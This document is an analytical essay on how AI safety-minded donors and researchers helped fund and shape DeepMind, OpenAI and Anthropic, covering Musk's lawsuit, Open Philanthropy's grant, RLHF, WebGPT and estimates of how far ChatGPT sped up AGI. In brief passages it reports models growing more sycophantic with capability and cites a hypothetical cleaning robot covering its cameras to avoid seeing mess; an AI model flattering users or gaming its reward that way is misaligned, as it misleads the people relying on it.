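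These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They show a fear of both AI and Google, and the fear of Google does more to explain why the two men started a laboratory. Someone who feared only AI could have paid for safety research, as Musk did in January 2015 when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found. To start building AI himself, Musk also had to believe that somebody would certainly build it and that Google was the wrong company to do so. *Superintelligence* could have given him reasons to hesitate, since Bostrom warned in it that competing projects would be tempted to skimp on safety.

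Musk's choice of name is further evidence of this. According to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, he first proposed calling the laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In the same email he offered it data from Tesla's sensors and suggested that employees could exchange some of their pay for shares in Y Combinator or SpaceX. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) also reports that the trial showed how much the founders wanted to overtake Google, then considered the leader in AI.

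Altman had good reason to write what Musk wanted to hear, because he was asking for Musk's help and Musk's fears had been public for nine months. His emails are therefore better evidence of what persuaded Musk than of what Altman believed. But Musk's backing was hard to replace. He helped attract researchers. Just before the launch, he also urged Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, and promised to provide whatever others didn't.

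The fear that one person would control AGI later divided the founders. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman. He reminded Musk that they all wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" by Hassabis, and objected to a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that this would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI. Its lawyers later told a jury that he had left after failing to get control.

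### What the court has decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. "I gave them free funding to create a startup," he told the court. He wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. Fortune (2026) reports that only two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint went to trial, after he dropped his fraud claims a few days before it began.

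On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. Mondaq's Chinese-language review of the case, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, notes that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they had found the claims out of time. They never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, so neither side can cite the verdict as a finding about what the founders intended. The emails remain good evidence because they were written years before the dispute. The testimony deserves more caution because the witnesses had billions of dollars at stake.

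Musk told his followers that he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but by mid-August he had not. He had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended, but the judge had not granted it. The remaining claims mostly concern competition, including whether OpenAI discouraged its investors from backing rivals. In July the judge appointed a mediator for these claims (MLex, 2026). Musk's companies also have a competition suit against OpenAI in Texas, over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones. A judge there has set the trial for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). These proceedings are unlikely to reveal much more about why OpenAI was founded.

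### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended the grant that critics most often bring up, $30 million for OpenAI at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had approached it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and took charge of overseeing safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, the study of future policy problems and good basic research.

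Open Philanthropy said openly that it was funding OpenAI mainly for influence, and that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the research its money would pay for. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped to make safety research more respectable and get to know leading researchers. It thought general support for OpenAI was probably good in itself, but in its published reasons it didn't weigh the possibility that its money would bring dangerous AI sooner.

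Open Philanthropy also discloses close personal ties on the grant page. Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy says it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the most promising laboratories largely because of its technical advisers' views, but it does not say which advisers it asked. Disclosing these ties lets outsiders judge for themselves, but a grant-maker whose advisers work for the applicant will find it hard to get a sceptical second opinion.

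Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes a three-year grant of $3.75 million to MIRI that October, one-eighth of what OpenAI received.

Karnofsky defended the OpenAI grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, but called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He guessed that without OpenAI a similar company would have existed and would have cared less about the risks. He also distinguished the grant from OpenAI's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

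The board seat is therefore the fairest test of the grant. Karnofsky was one of eight directors when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, and he was still on the board when it accepted Microsoft's investment and trained GPT-3. Outsiders can't tell what he changed, because directors exert much of their influence in private conversations. He left in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. She later said that the board was not told about ChatGPT in advance and learned of its release on Twitter. Whatever the seat had achieved earlier, managers did not feel they had to consult the board about the product that started the race.

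### How far the money went

By OpenAI's own account, its non-profit raised about $130 million in donations, far short of the $1 billion announced at its launch. Open Philanthropy's grant was 23 per cent of the donations and Musk gave $38 million, so two donors worried about AI supplied just over half of OpenAI's funding before it took investors.

The yearly payments were also large relative to OpenAI's costs at the time. OpenAI spent about $8 million on cloud computing in 2017, roughly a quarter of its total costs that year. A $10 million payment would have covered about a third of the total, and the whole grant would have covered about one year at the 2017 rate.

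Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, 33 times the grant, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest a further sum that newspapers reported as $10 billion, more than 300 times the grant. In December 2018, Musk had warned his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google, adding, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Training GPT-3 cost much less than that. Lambda, a company that rents out graphics chips, estimated in 2020 that one training run would cost at least $4.6 million at the cheapest cloud prices, and press reports put the figure at about $12 million. The grant could have paid for the run between two and six times over, though neither estimate covers salaries or failed experiments. But the grant was nearly over by then, and while it lasted OpenAI spent heavily on robotics and on a program that played the video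 game Dota 2. GPT-1, its first step towards ChatGPT, was trained for a month on eight graphics chips, which almost any university department could have afforded.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, later reviewed messages from the time and discussed them with Karnofsky. He concluded that there was "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, which is hard to dispute because OpenAI had already been running for over a year. He thought the most likely difference was that OpenAI would have had to raise money and create its for-profit company before 2019. Another possibility was that the original donors would have given more.

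If Moskovitz is right, the grant may have put off OpenAI's dependence on commercial investors by some months. He isn't a neutral judge of his own giving, but his view is supported by the fact that $30 million covered about a year's costs at most, and less as spending grew. The grant could still have affected research. Someone replying to him compared research to drawing balls from an urn, with each draw costing $1 million and having a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough impressive enough to attract investors. On these invented odds, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough, and a laboratory with $130 million has a 73 per cent chance. Ten percentage points would be a considerable effect for one grant, but the effect shrinks almost to nothing if the laboratory could have raised the $30 million from someone else. OpenAI probably could have, since it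 had several billionaires behind it.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to invest that didn't depend on AI safety. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models. Musk had feared that Google might misuse AGI, while Scott was worried about ordinary products such as search and email. But OpenAI had to exist before Microsoft could invest in it, and donors had by then kept it running for more than three years.

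### Anthropic's first investors

Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. He has said they all believed that models would keep improving with more training computation and that larger models alone would not make AI safe. He has denied that they left over the deal with Microsoft, and has said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company and better to pursue your own. The founders of Anthropic therefore disagreed with OpenAI about safety and whom to trust with it, but not about whether to build larger models.

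Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the biggest donors in effective altruism. About $500 million of this came from him or his companies, some 70 per cent of what Anthropic had raised in the two rounds. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. He had used customers' deposits for investments of this kind. In 2024 the people winding up FTX sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay its creditors.

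Anthropic would probably have found investors without any of these people, because its founders had just built GPT-3, but it might have raised less. Cohere, a language model company started by former Google researchers, raised $40 million from ordinary venture investors in September 2021, about a third of what Anthropic had raised in Tallinn's round four months earlier.

Anthropic's money may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner by funding a rival chatbot, though none of it paid for ChatGPT's training. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic helped persuade OpenAI's managers to release ChatGPT. Anthropic was then still holding Claude back.

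### Whether small sums had large effects

| Money | Laboratory | Amount | What the giver wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund, Tallinn and Musk, from 2010 | DeepMind | At least £1.4 million and $5 million | Mixed: a return on the shares, an ambitious project, and for some of them a say over safety |
| Google's purchase, 2014 | DeepMind | $650 million (reported) | Commercial |
| Musk's donations, from 2015 | OpenAI | $38 million | Mixed: safer AI, and a rival to Google |
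| Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | To reduce risk |
| Microsoft's first investment, 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Commercial |
| Tallinn's round, 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | Mixed: a careful laboratory, and shares in it |
| Bankman-Fried's round, 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million | Mixed, as in 2021 |

Only Open Philanthropy's grant was plainly a gift to reduce the risks of AI. The "mixed" entries are harder to judge, because an investor who fears AI can also expect to get rich from it, and nobody can say which motive would have been enough alone. Counting all the money from people worried about AI would overstate how much the safety cause paid for, but counting only the grant would leave out Musk, who would hardly have backed a non-profit AI laboratory in 2015 if he had thought AI was harmless.

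Some people think the approval that came with the grant mattered more than the money. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted the standing of a serious AI safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His premise about its size is weak, because the grant equaled a third of a year's costs. The grant could still have given OpenAI that standing, whether or not OpenAI sought it. A young researcher deciding where to work on alignment would reasonably have noticed that the field's largest funder had put most of its AI safety money into OpenAI.

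The grant is more likely to have drawn later recruits than the people who mattered most. Amodei and Christiano already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced it, so it can't have drawn them in. More likely, their presence helped attract the grant. Irving joined a few months later, but no public evidence suggests that he came because of the grant. Ngo and others who joined in later years had much more to go on, including the reputations of these three men. The grant had some value as an endorsement that confirmed what people already believed, but it doesn't deserve credit for everything they went on to build.

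The case for an outsized effect is much stronger for the earliest money. Thiel paid for AGI research at DeepMind when very few investors would have considered it. Google then bought DeepMind, the sale frightened Musk, and Musk helped to start OpenAI. If DeepMind had failed to find an investor in 2010, Google might not have owned the leading AGI laboratory in 2015, and Altman's email would have lacked its best argument. But Google would still have had a strong AI division, including Sutskever, so Musk and Altman might still have had enough reason to compete with it.

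Altman seems to have had this history in mind when he wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his account of that decision should be taken seriously. But he also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, who had become one of the harshest critics of companies like OpenAI, by crediting him with helping them.

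A record of another investor ready to back DeepMind in 2010 would count against Altman's claim, because it would make the introduction to Thiel much less important. So would private messages from 2014 and 2015 showing that Musk and Altman wanted a rival to Google before they had read anything about superintelligence, or that they got their fears from people who owed nothing to Yudkowsky. Bostrom's book doesn't count much against the claim, because Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work and thanked him in it. The emails released so far contain neither kind of evidence.

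Yudkowsky probably helped create two of the three laboratories, but Altman's claim that he did more for AGI "than anyone else" is much harder to defend. He would have to have done more than the people who invented the methods on which all three laboratories depend. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that beat every rival at recognising images, which convinced large companies to spend heavily on the technology. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. Neither group needed Yudkowsky's ideas or his friends' money, and without their work DeepMind and OpenAI would have had far less to scale up.

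## Whether the work was done for the sake of alignment

Musk and Tallinn could fear AI and still hope to profit from it, and the researchers who built the first chatbots may also have had mixed motives. Their motives matter a great deal to Ngo's charge, which is about whom to trust. Someone who honestly misjudged a risk may judge the next one better, but people who found a noble reason to do whatever brought them money and standing will probably do the same again.

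The best evidence of motive is what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out.

### WebGPT and honesty

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser to search the web, follow links and copy passages to cite. They collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the model's answers. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task 56 per cent of the time.

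Among the alignment-motivated researchers who apparently joined because of Schulman's argument about honesty, *What just happened?* names Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

A reader would not guess this from the paper's introduction alone. Nakano and colleagues begin by saying that systems which answer questions at length could become one of the main ways people learn about the world. They take up truthfulness as a research aim only in the discussion near the end, where they also suggest that debate could help with one weakness of their method, which rewards a model for citing whatever sources raters will find convincing. But researchers who want others in machine learning to read their work have good reason to start with the task and the result, so the order shows little about motive.

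The acknowledgements in the WebGPT paper thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy. So the alignment case for WebGPT was probably there from the start, rather than added later by Schulman to attract recruits. The paper also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in arguing that developers should have to provide stronger proof of safety before they give more capable models access to the web.

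The results gave some support to the honesty argument. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75 per cent of the time, and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT said that you might cut yourself. But WebGPT also said that wishes can come true by the power of thought, and the researchers warned that its citations could make people trust it too much.

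One of the WebGPT researchers' colleagues on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team rejected the argument. In a comment on *What just happened?*, this person recalls telling everyone involved that it was obviously a bad reason for the project. They were evidently able to decline to take part, and worked instead on what goes wrong when a model learns to satisfy an imperfect measure too well. They no longer think this work helps with alignment, but they are confident that it didn't advance capabilities.

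As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Schulman also connected the two in a May 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the obvious next version of WebGPT was a conversational one. The team had planned to include browsing but came to care less about it because the new base model already knew so much.

OpenAI therefore released ChatGPT without the browser, the part of WebGPT meant to make it honest, and ChatGPT invented references. This is good evidence that honesty did not decide the design by late 2022. We can infer little from it about why Hilton, Wu or Saunders had joined WebGPT, before anyone had chosen to leave out the browser.

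### Building an assistant in order to align it

Anthropic's motive is better documented, because its first paper, published in December 2021, gives alignment as the reason for building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The researchers first tried showing models sample conversations with such an assistant, which improved the behaviour of large models without making them less able. They then found that models trained on rankings of answers learned to tell good behaviour from bad much better than models trained to imitate good answers.

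Ngo objects that Anthropic invented an assistant in order to have something to align. The paper's title suggests an answer by calling the assistant a laboratory. Medical researchers breed mice with a disease so that they can study treatments, and nobody accuses them of spreading it. The comparison holds as long as the assistant is kept for research, as Anthropic's was for most of 2022. Keeping it there put the company at some disadvantage, which supports its account of why it built the assistant. Once Anthropic was selling Claude, the comparison no longer held and the company needed another justification.

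Anthropic's second paper on the subject, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), described updating the assistant about once a week with new human judgements. The researchers asked whether this training would make models less capable, and found that large models improved on almost all the standard language tests. This result would please a manager who only wanted a better product as much as a researcher who fears AI, since careless companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that doesn't weaken their models.

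The word "harmless" causes a similar problem. Ngo points out in *What just happened?* that the second paper's main examples of harm involve gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy", and opinions on gay marriage. A later Anthropic paper, on provoking models into bad behaviour, lists six kinds of harm in its introduction. Ngo regards only one of them, leaking personal information, as clearly non-partisan. He thinks "alignment" came to include controlling which opinions a model may express.

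He describes something similar at OpenAI, where early work of this kind aimed to stop users from generating pornography with the company's models. Most of the alignment researchers there saw it as practice for guardrails against much worse things. One commenter wondered whether blocking pornography was a natural test for methods that would later stop models from explaining how to make biological weapons. That seems plausible, but any company would want a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, so this kind of work is poor evidence that the people doing it were worried about catastrophe.

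### Schulman's aims

Schulman's early publications are mixed evidence of whether he was working for the sake of alignment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover its own cameras so that it sees no mess. The 2017 paper on his PPO algorithm isn't about safety. Schulman and his co-authors wanted a method that was simpler and more reliable than existing ones, and they tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

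In the 2024 interview, he said that if AGI arrived much sooner than expected, developers might want to slow down training and deployment until they were sure they could handle it safely. But when he described how ChatGPT was developed, he talked about follow-up questions and help with writing code, and did not present it as an alignment project.

That August he left OpenAI for Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. About six months later he left Anthropic and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

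Judging by his career, Schulman seems to take alignment seriously but not to choose every job by it. Christiano guessed that Schulman mainly wanted to make useful things, while Habryka guessed that a forceful argument about commercial effects would have stopped him. Schulman's career fits Christiano's guess somewhat better. If Christiano is right, Schulman had little need to deceive himself about WebGPT or ChatGPT. He could have believed that WebGPT would make models more honest and also wanted to build it because people would use it.

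### An attempt to measure the overlap

Another approach is to ignore researchers' intentions and ask whether their measures of success differed from ordinary measures of capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried this for a wide range of safety tests. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the tests on a common scale, then used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differed most:

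capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's result on one test, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and each w is the weight the technique gives that test. This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results.

They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

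1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose there are five models, and the safety test swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four models have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
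|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Another language model rates its conversation highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers to those of other models | 62.1% |
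| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user wants | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the tests of alignment with human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so these two correlate with capability tests about as strongly as those tests correlate with each other. The last row is an exception, because more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Reducing this tendency therefore takes work beyond making models larger.

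Ren and colleagues write that many scalable oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement", because researchers test them on question sets such as GPQA and QuALITY. Their figures don't support a claim this strong. In an experiment on debate, for example, researchers need questions that the human judge can't easily answer, but they are measuring whether the debate helps the judge, not how well the model would answer the questions by itself.

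The correlations also can't show what caused what. A developer that can afford more computing can usually afford more human feedback, which could raise both scores. Base models partly avoid this problem because they had no such feedback. Their MT-Bench scores still had a correlation of 64.2 per cent with their capabilities, so a more capable model probably does please people more even without alignment training. But Ngo's historical claim is about the effect of alignment training. He thinks it made models more useful and easier to sell, and we can't tell whether it did by comparing finished models.

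Nor can we assume that a test which overlaps with capabilities in 2024 did so when researchers first chose it. TruthfulQA is a good example. Nakano and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 did not give a higher share of true and informative answers, whereas larger versions of WebGPT did. In 2021 honesty therefore looked like a problem that scaling would not fix, and a researcher could reasonably think that work on it was distinct from making models bigger. (The later figure of 81.2 per cent is for a multiple-choice version of the test, which may account for part of the difference.)

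Ren and colleagues leave motive open, writing that people can exploit the confusion "intentionally or not". Their senior author, Dan Hendrycks, has his own views on which safety research is worthwhile, but he also helped to create ETHICS, which did badly by their standard, so they weren't simply protecting their own work. The models they studied are from 2024 or earlier, and a commenter on *What just happened?* asked for figures on models from 2025 and 2026. Developers train recent models much more heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which could have strengthened some of these correlations and weakened others.

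### Belief, self-deception or disagreement

Some of the researchers were willing to give up money or standing to reduce the risk, as one would expect if they sincerely believed that their work reduced it. Christiano left OpenAI within a year of GPT-3 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit where he worked on theory and where Hilton later joined him. Christiano then worked in the American government, and has recently returned to spending more of his time on theory. Irving went to the British government's AI Security Institute.

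One commenter argued that these moves would be surprising if Christiano and Hilton had worked on RLHF and WebGPT because it felt important to be near the centre of things. Ngo replied that a person who has spent a few years at an AI company has less to gain by staying. He gave Christiano and Irving some credit for going into government, but not much, because he thinks they exchanged one kind of power for another. His point about government is fair, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose a small theory group, which offers little power of either kind.

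Other people held back from the start. According to *What just happened?*, a researcher known as Janus knew more than a year before most people that language models reason better when they write out their steps, but didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Jan Kulveit says that his group in Prague had similar ideas in early 2023, didn't pursue them, and then had trouble keeping its staff and raising money. He complains that people get almost no credit for holding back. These people acted on their worries to their own disadvantage, but they weren't the ones who built the assistants.

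If people were rationalising instead, they should come to believe whatever suits their employer and keep their doubts to themselves. Ngo offers himself as an example. He says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he flinched from the thought that Altman's safety arguments might be insincere. He also looked for public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there and found only an endorsement of its safety team, though he adds that he and most of his colleagues did no better. Kulveit thinks that such pressure changes what people believe as well as what they say, and that clever people just produce better justifications.

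Enjoying the work may have had the same effect. Another commenter remembers Amodei staying up late to write code when he was new to machine learning, excited that he might be really good at it. The commenter thinks this was probably a more authentic motive than any theory about computing overhangs. Enjoying the work isn't dishonest, but it makes people more willing to accept an argument for continuing it.

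This explanation is weak because it fits almost anything. One reader pointed out that Ngo's criticism has won him approval, perhaps more respect than he had at OpenAI, so he might be following his incentives too. Ngo accepts that the money and prestige he got from OpenAI are reasons to be sceptical of him. If both defending a company and attacking it count as seeking approval, we learn nothing from either. The silence inside OpenAI is better evidence, because Ngo can say from experience what kept him silent.

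If the disagreement was honest, we would expect colleagues under the same pressures to reach different conclusions, and their views to follow from things they already believed. There is some evidence for this. According to Ngo, Christiano and Irving disagreed about scaling up GPT-2, though they worked on closely related projects at the same company. Christiano had also argued in 2016, before he joined OpenAI full time, that AGI might come from existing methods and that researchers should learn to align such systems, so he didn't need an OpenAI salary to reach that view.

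A commenter who favours this explanation gave two examples of how it could work. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research, say 90 per cent, will worry less about capabilities arriving early. So will someone who cares more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about improving the odds of survival.

But if these were honest mistakes about hard questions, some researchers at the companies should have abandoned profitable projects that were in fact harmless about as often as others pursued harmful ones. The record at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic looks much more one-sided.

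Selection might explain this even if nobody deceived themselves. A commenter suggested that competitive fields tend to promote people who want power, even when most people in them have good intentions. Projects can be selected in a similar way. A company will give more staff and chips to work that looks useful to customers, so even if all its researchers are sincere, those who believe in that work end up with large teams, while those who doubt it leave or keep small ones. WebGPT could have attracted people who cared about honesty, and OpenAI could then have expanded it for other reasons.

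Since ChatGPT, the name of a researcher's field has become poor evidence of their motives. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide aimed partly at people who work on capabilities, recommends alignment to them because it still has plenty of room for new papers and can help to launch products. Its leading example of work that serves both purposes is RLHF. In 2017, when RLHF was used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, hardly anyone could have expected to get rich from it, so choosing to work on it then is better evidence of a person's motives than choosing it now.

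Irving felt uneasy at the laboratories about arguments he often thought correct, which doesn't fit neatly with any of these explanations. Someone who had rationalised successfully would have felt more comfortable. His unease makes more sense if he had made a difficult judgement in good faith and knew how well the answer suited his employer. But he wrote about it after leaving, when he had a reason to explain the move.

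In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes that people make such cases easier to judge by saying publicly what their decisions depend on, and by admitting when they turn out to be wrong or change their minds. Ngo says that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, its employees and the alignment field could have responded when the company began advancing them.

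## How much sooner it happened, and how credit is divided

Hardly anyone has publicly estimated how much ChatGPT shortened the time to AGI. Christiano and Habryka did so in early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Both were guessing, but they explained enough of their reasoning for others to check it.

### Ten billion dollars

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and made OpenAI more valuable. Christiano called this totally unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added even that much to OpenAI's valuation, which also reflected GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex. Much of the money would have come anyway, so he thought it made more sense to ask how much of it had come sooner, and by how long.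 Habryka replied that he had meant investment across the whole industry, including Google's spending on its own AI work.

Christiano asked how large that total was. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion in new companies and the rest inside established ones. He thought the total could easily differ by half from year to year, and that the success or failure of particular products explained about half of this variation. Products would then account for swings of $50 billion to $125 billion. $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent of that, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

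Christiano's correction about variances made this claim easier to defend. If products typically move investment by $50 billion, a cause that moves it by $10 billion accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance. If they typically move it by $125 billion, that share falls to 0.6 per cent. After seeing how broadly Habryka was defining investment, Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree. An extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on Habryka's total.

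Another participant thought the total was inflated. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI, paid their staff $300,000 on average and spent twice as much on equipment as on pay, each could employ about 55,000 people on AI, a huge share of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The participant guessed that the four had invested about $50 billion in total. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio of equipment spending to pay, which the participant admitted might be too low. A company that spends nine dollars on chips and buildings for every dollar of pay needs fewer than 17,000 people to spend $50 billion.

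If total investment was smaller, the same extra investment due to ChatGPT would be a larger percentage increase. For example, if established companies invested $50 billion and new ones $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would be an increase of almost 7 per cent.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that raising investment by 2 to 5 per cent could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Allowing for other factors, he thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. He said he hadn't thought about it much.

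He didn't publish a calculation, but a simple one gives similar numbers. If investment is growing steadily, a permanent increase means that it reaches every later level a little sooner. The time gained, in years, is

ln(1 + extra investment) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

where both quantities are fractions of the total. With investment doubling every year, an extra 2 per cent gains a week and a half and an extra 5 per cent gains just under four weeks. Progress also depends on skilled people and on ideas that take time to work out. If money accounts for half of it, the gain falls to between about five days and two weeks.

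A single year's increase matters less because it soon becomes small compared with what companies spend. Five per cent of a year's investment pays for about two and a half weeks of work at that year's rate of spending. If companies are investing four times as much by the time AGI is close, the same sum pays for less than five days.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He multiplied the effect of the ChatGPT money by three to five because he expected much more of it than of other AI money to go directly into building AGI. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on AGI research brings AGI closer ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. On that guess, if a third of the ChatGPT money went to AGI research and almost none of the other money did, the average ChatGPT dollar would have four times the effect of other AI dollars. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives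 3 to 10 weeks, so Habryka's assumption about where the money would go explains most of their disagreement.

Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Such a chance can raise the average estimate considerably. A 5 per cent chance of bringing AGI forward by two years, for example, adds five weeks to it. Christiano's range may be a better guess at the most likely effect even if Habryka's is a better average. Neither man had a way to measure how likely a runaway race was.

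### Taking away the release, the method or the whole community

These estimates are for a scenario in which OpenAI did not decide to release ChatGPT in November 2022 but still had everything else it had then, including RLHF, the GPT-3.5 models and GPT-4, which it had finished training that August. The public would probably have discovered chatbots some months later, so an estimate of a few weeks is not surprising.

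Removing RLHF itself is a separate counterfactual. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies a speedup of at least 4 to 8 weeks, before subtracting anything for people who would have developed it later. Christiano thought imitation would have worked nearly as well, so in his view RLHF accounted for little of the one to four weeks.

The largest estimate comes from a commenter on *What just happened?*, who put the effect of the whole AI safety community at two to four years at most, without giving a calculation. This is many times larger than Habryka's figure, but the two don't conflict, because removing the whole community also removes the early money for DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI as it happened and Amodei's work on GPT-3. Habryka himself guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

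| What is missing from the imagined history | Whose estimate | How much later advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Christiano, 2023 | 1 to 4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | Habryka, 2023 | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT | Implied by Habryka's figures | At least 4 to 8 weeks |
| The whole AI safety community | A commenter, 2026 | At most 24 to 48 months |

These are all estimates of when advanced AI arrives, a date that can change much less than the date of the first good chatbot. Without alignment researchers, the public might have waited another year or two for something like ChatGPT. Meanwhile, chips would have kept getting cheaper and researchers would have kept publishing. Companies that started late could have made up part of the delay, so a delay of a year or two in ChatGPT doesn't imply an equal delay in AGI.

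The release may also have slowed AI down. One participant in the 2023 discussion argued that large companies often welcome regulation that they can afford and their smaller competitors can't, and that a run of startling products might frighten the public into supporting it. Some of this happened in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months, but the laboratories didn't pause.

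### What the companies did next

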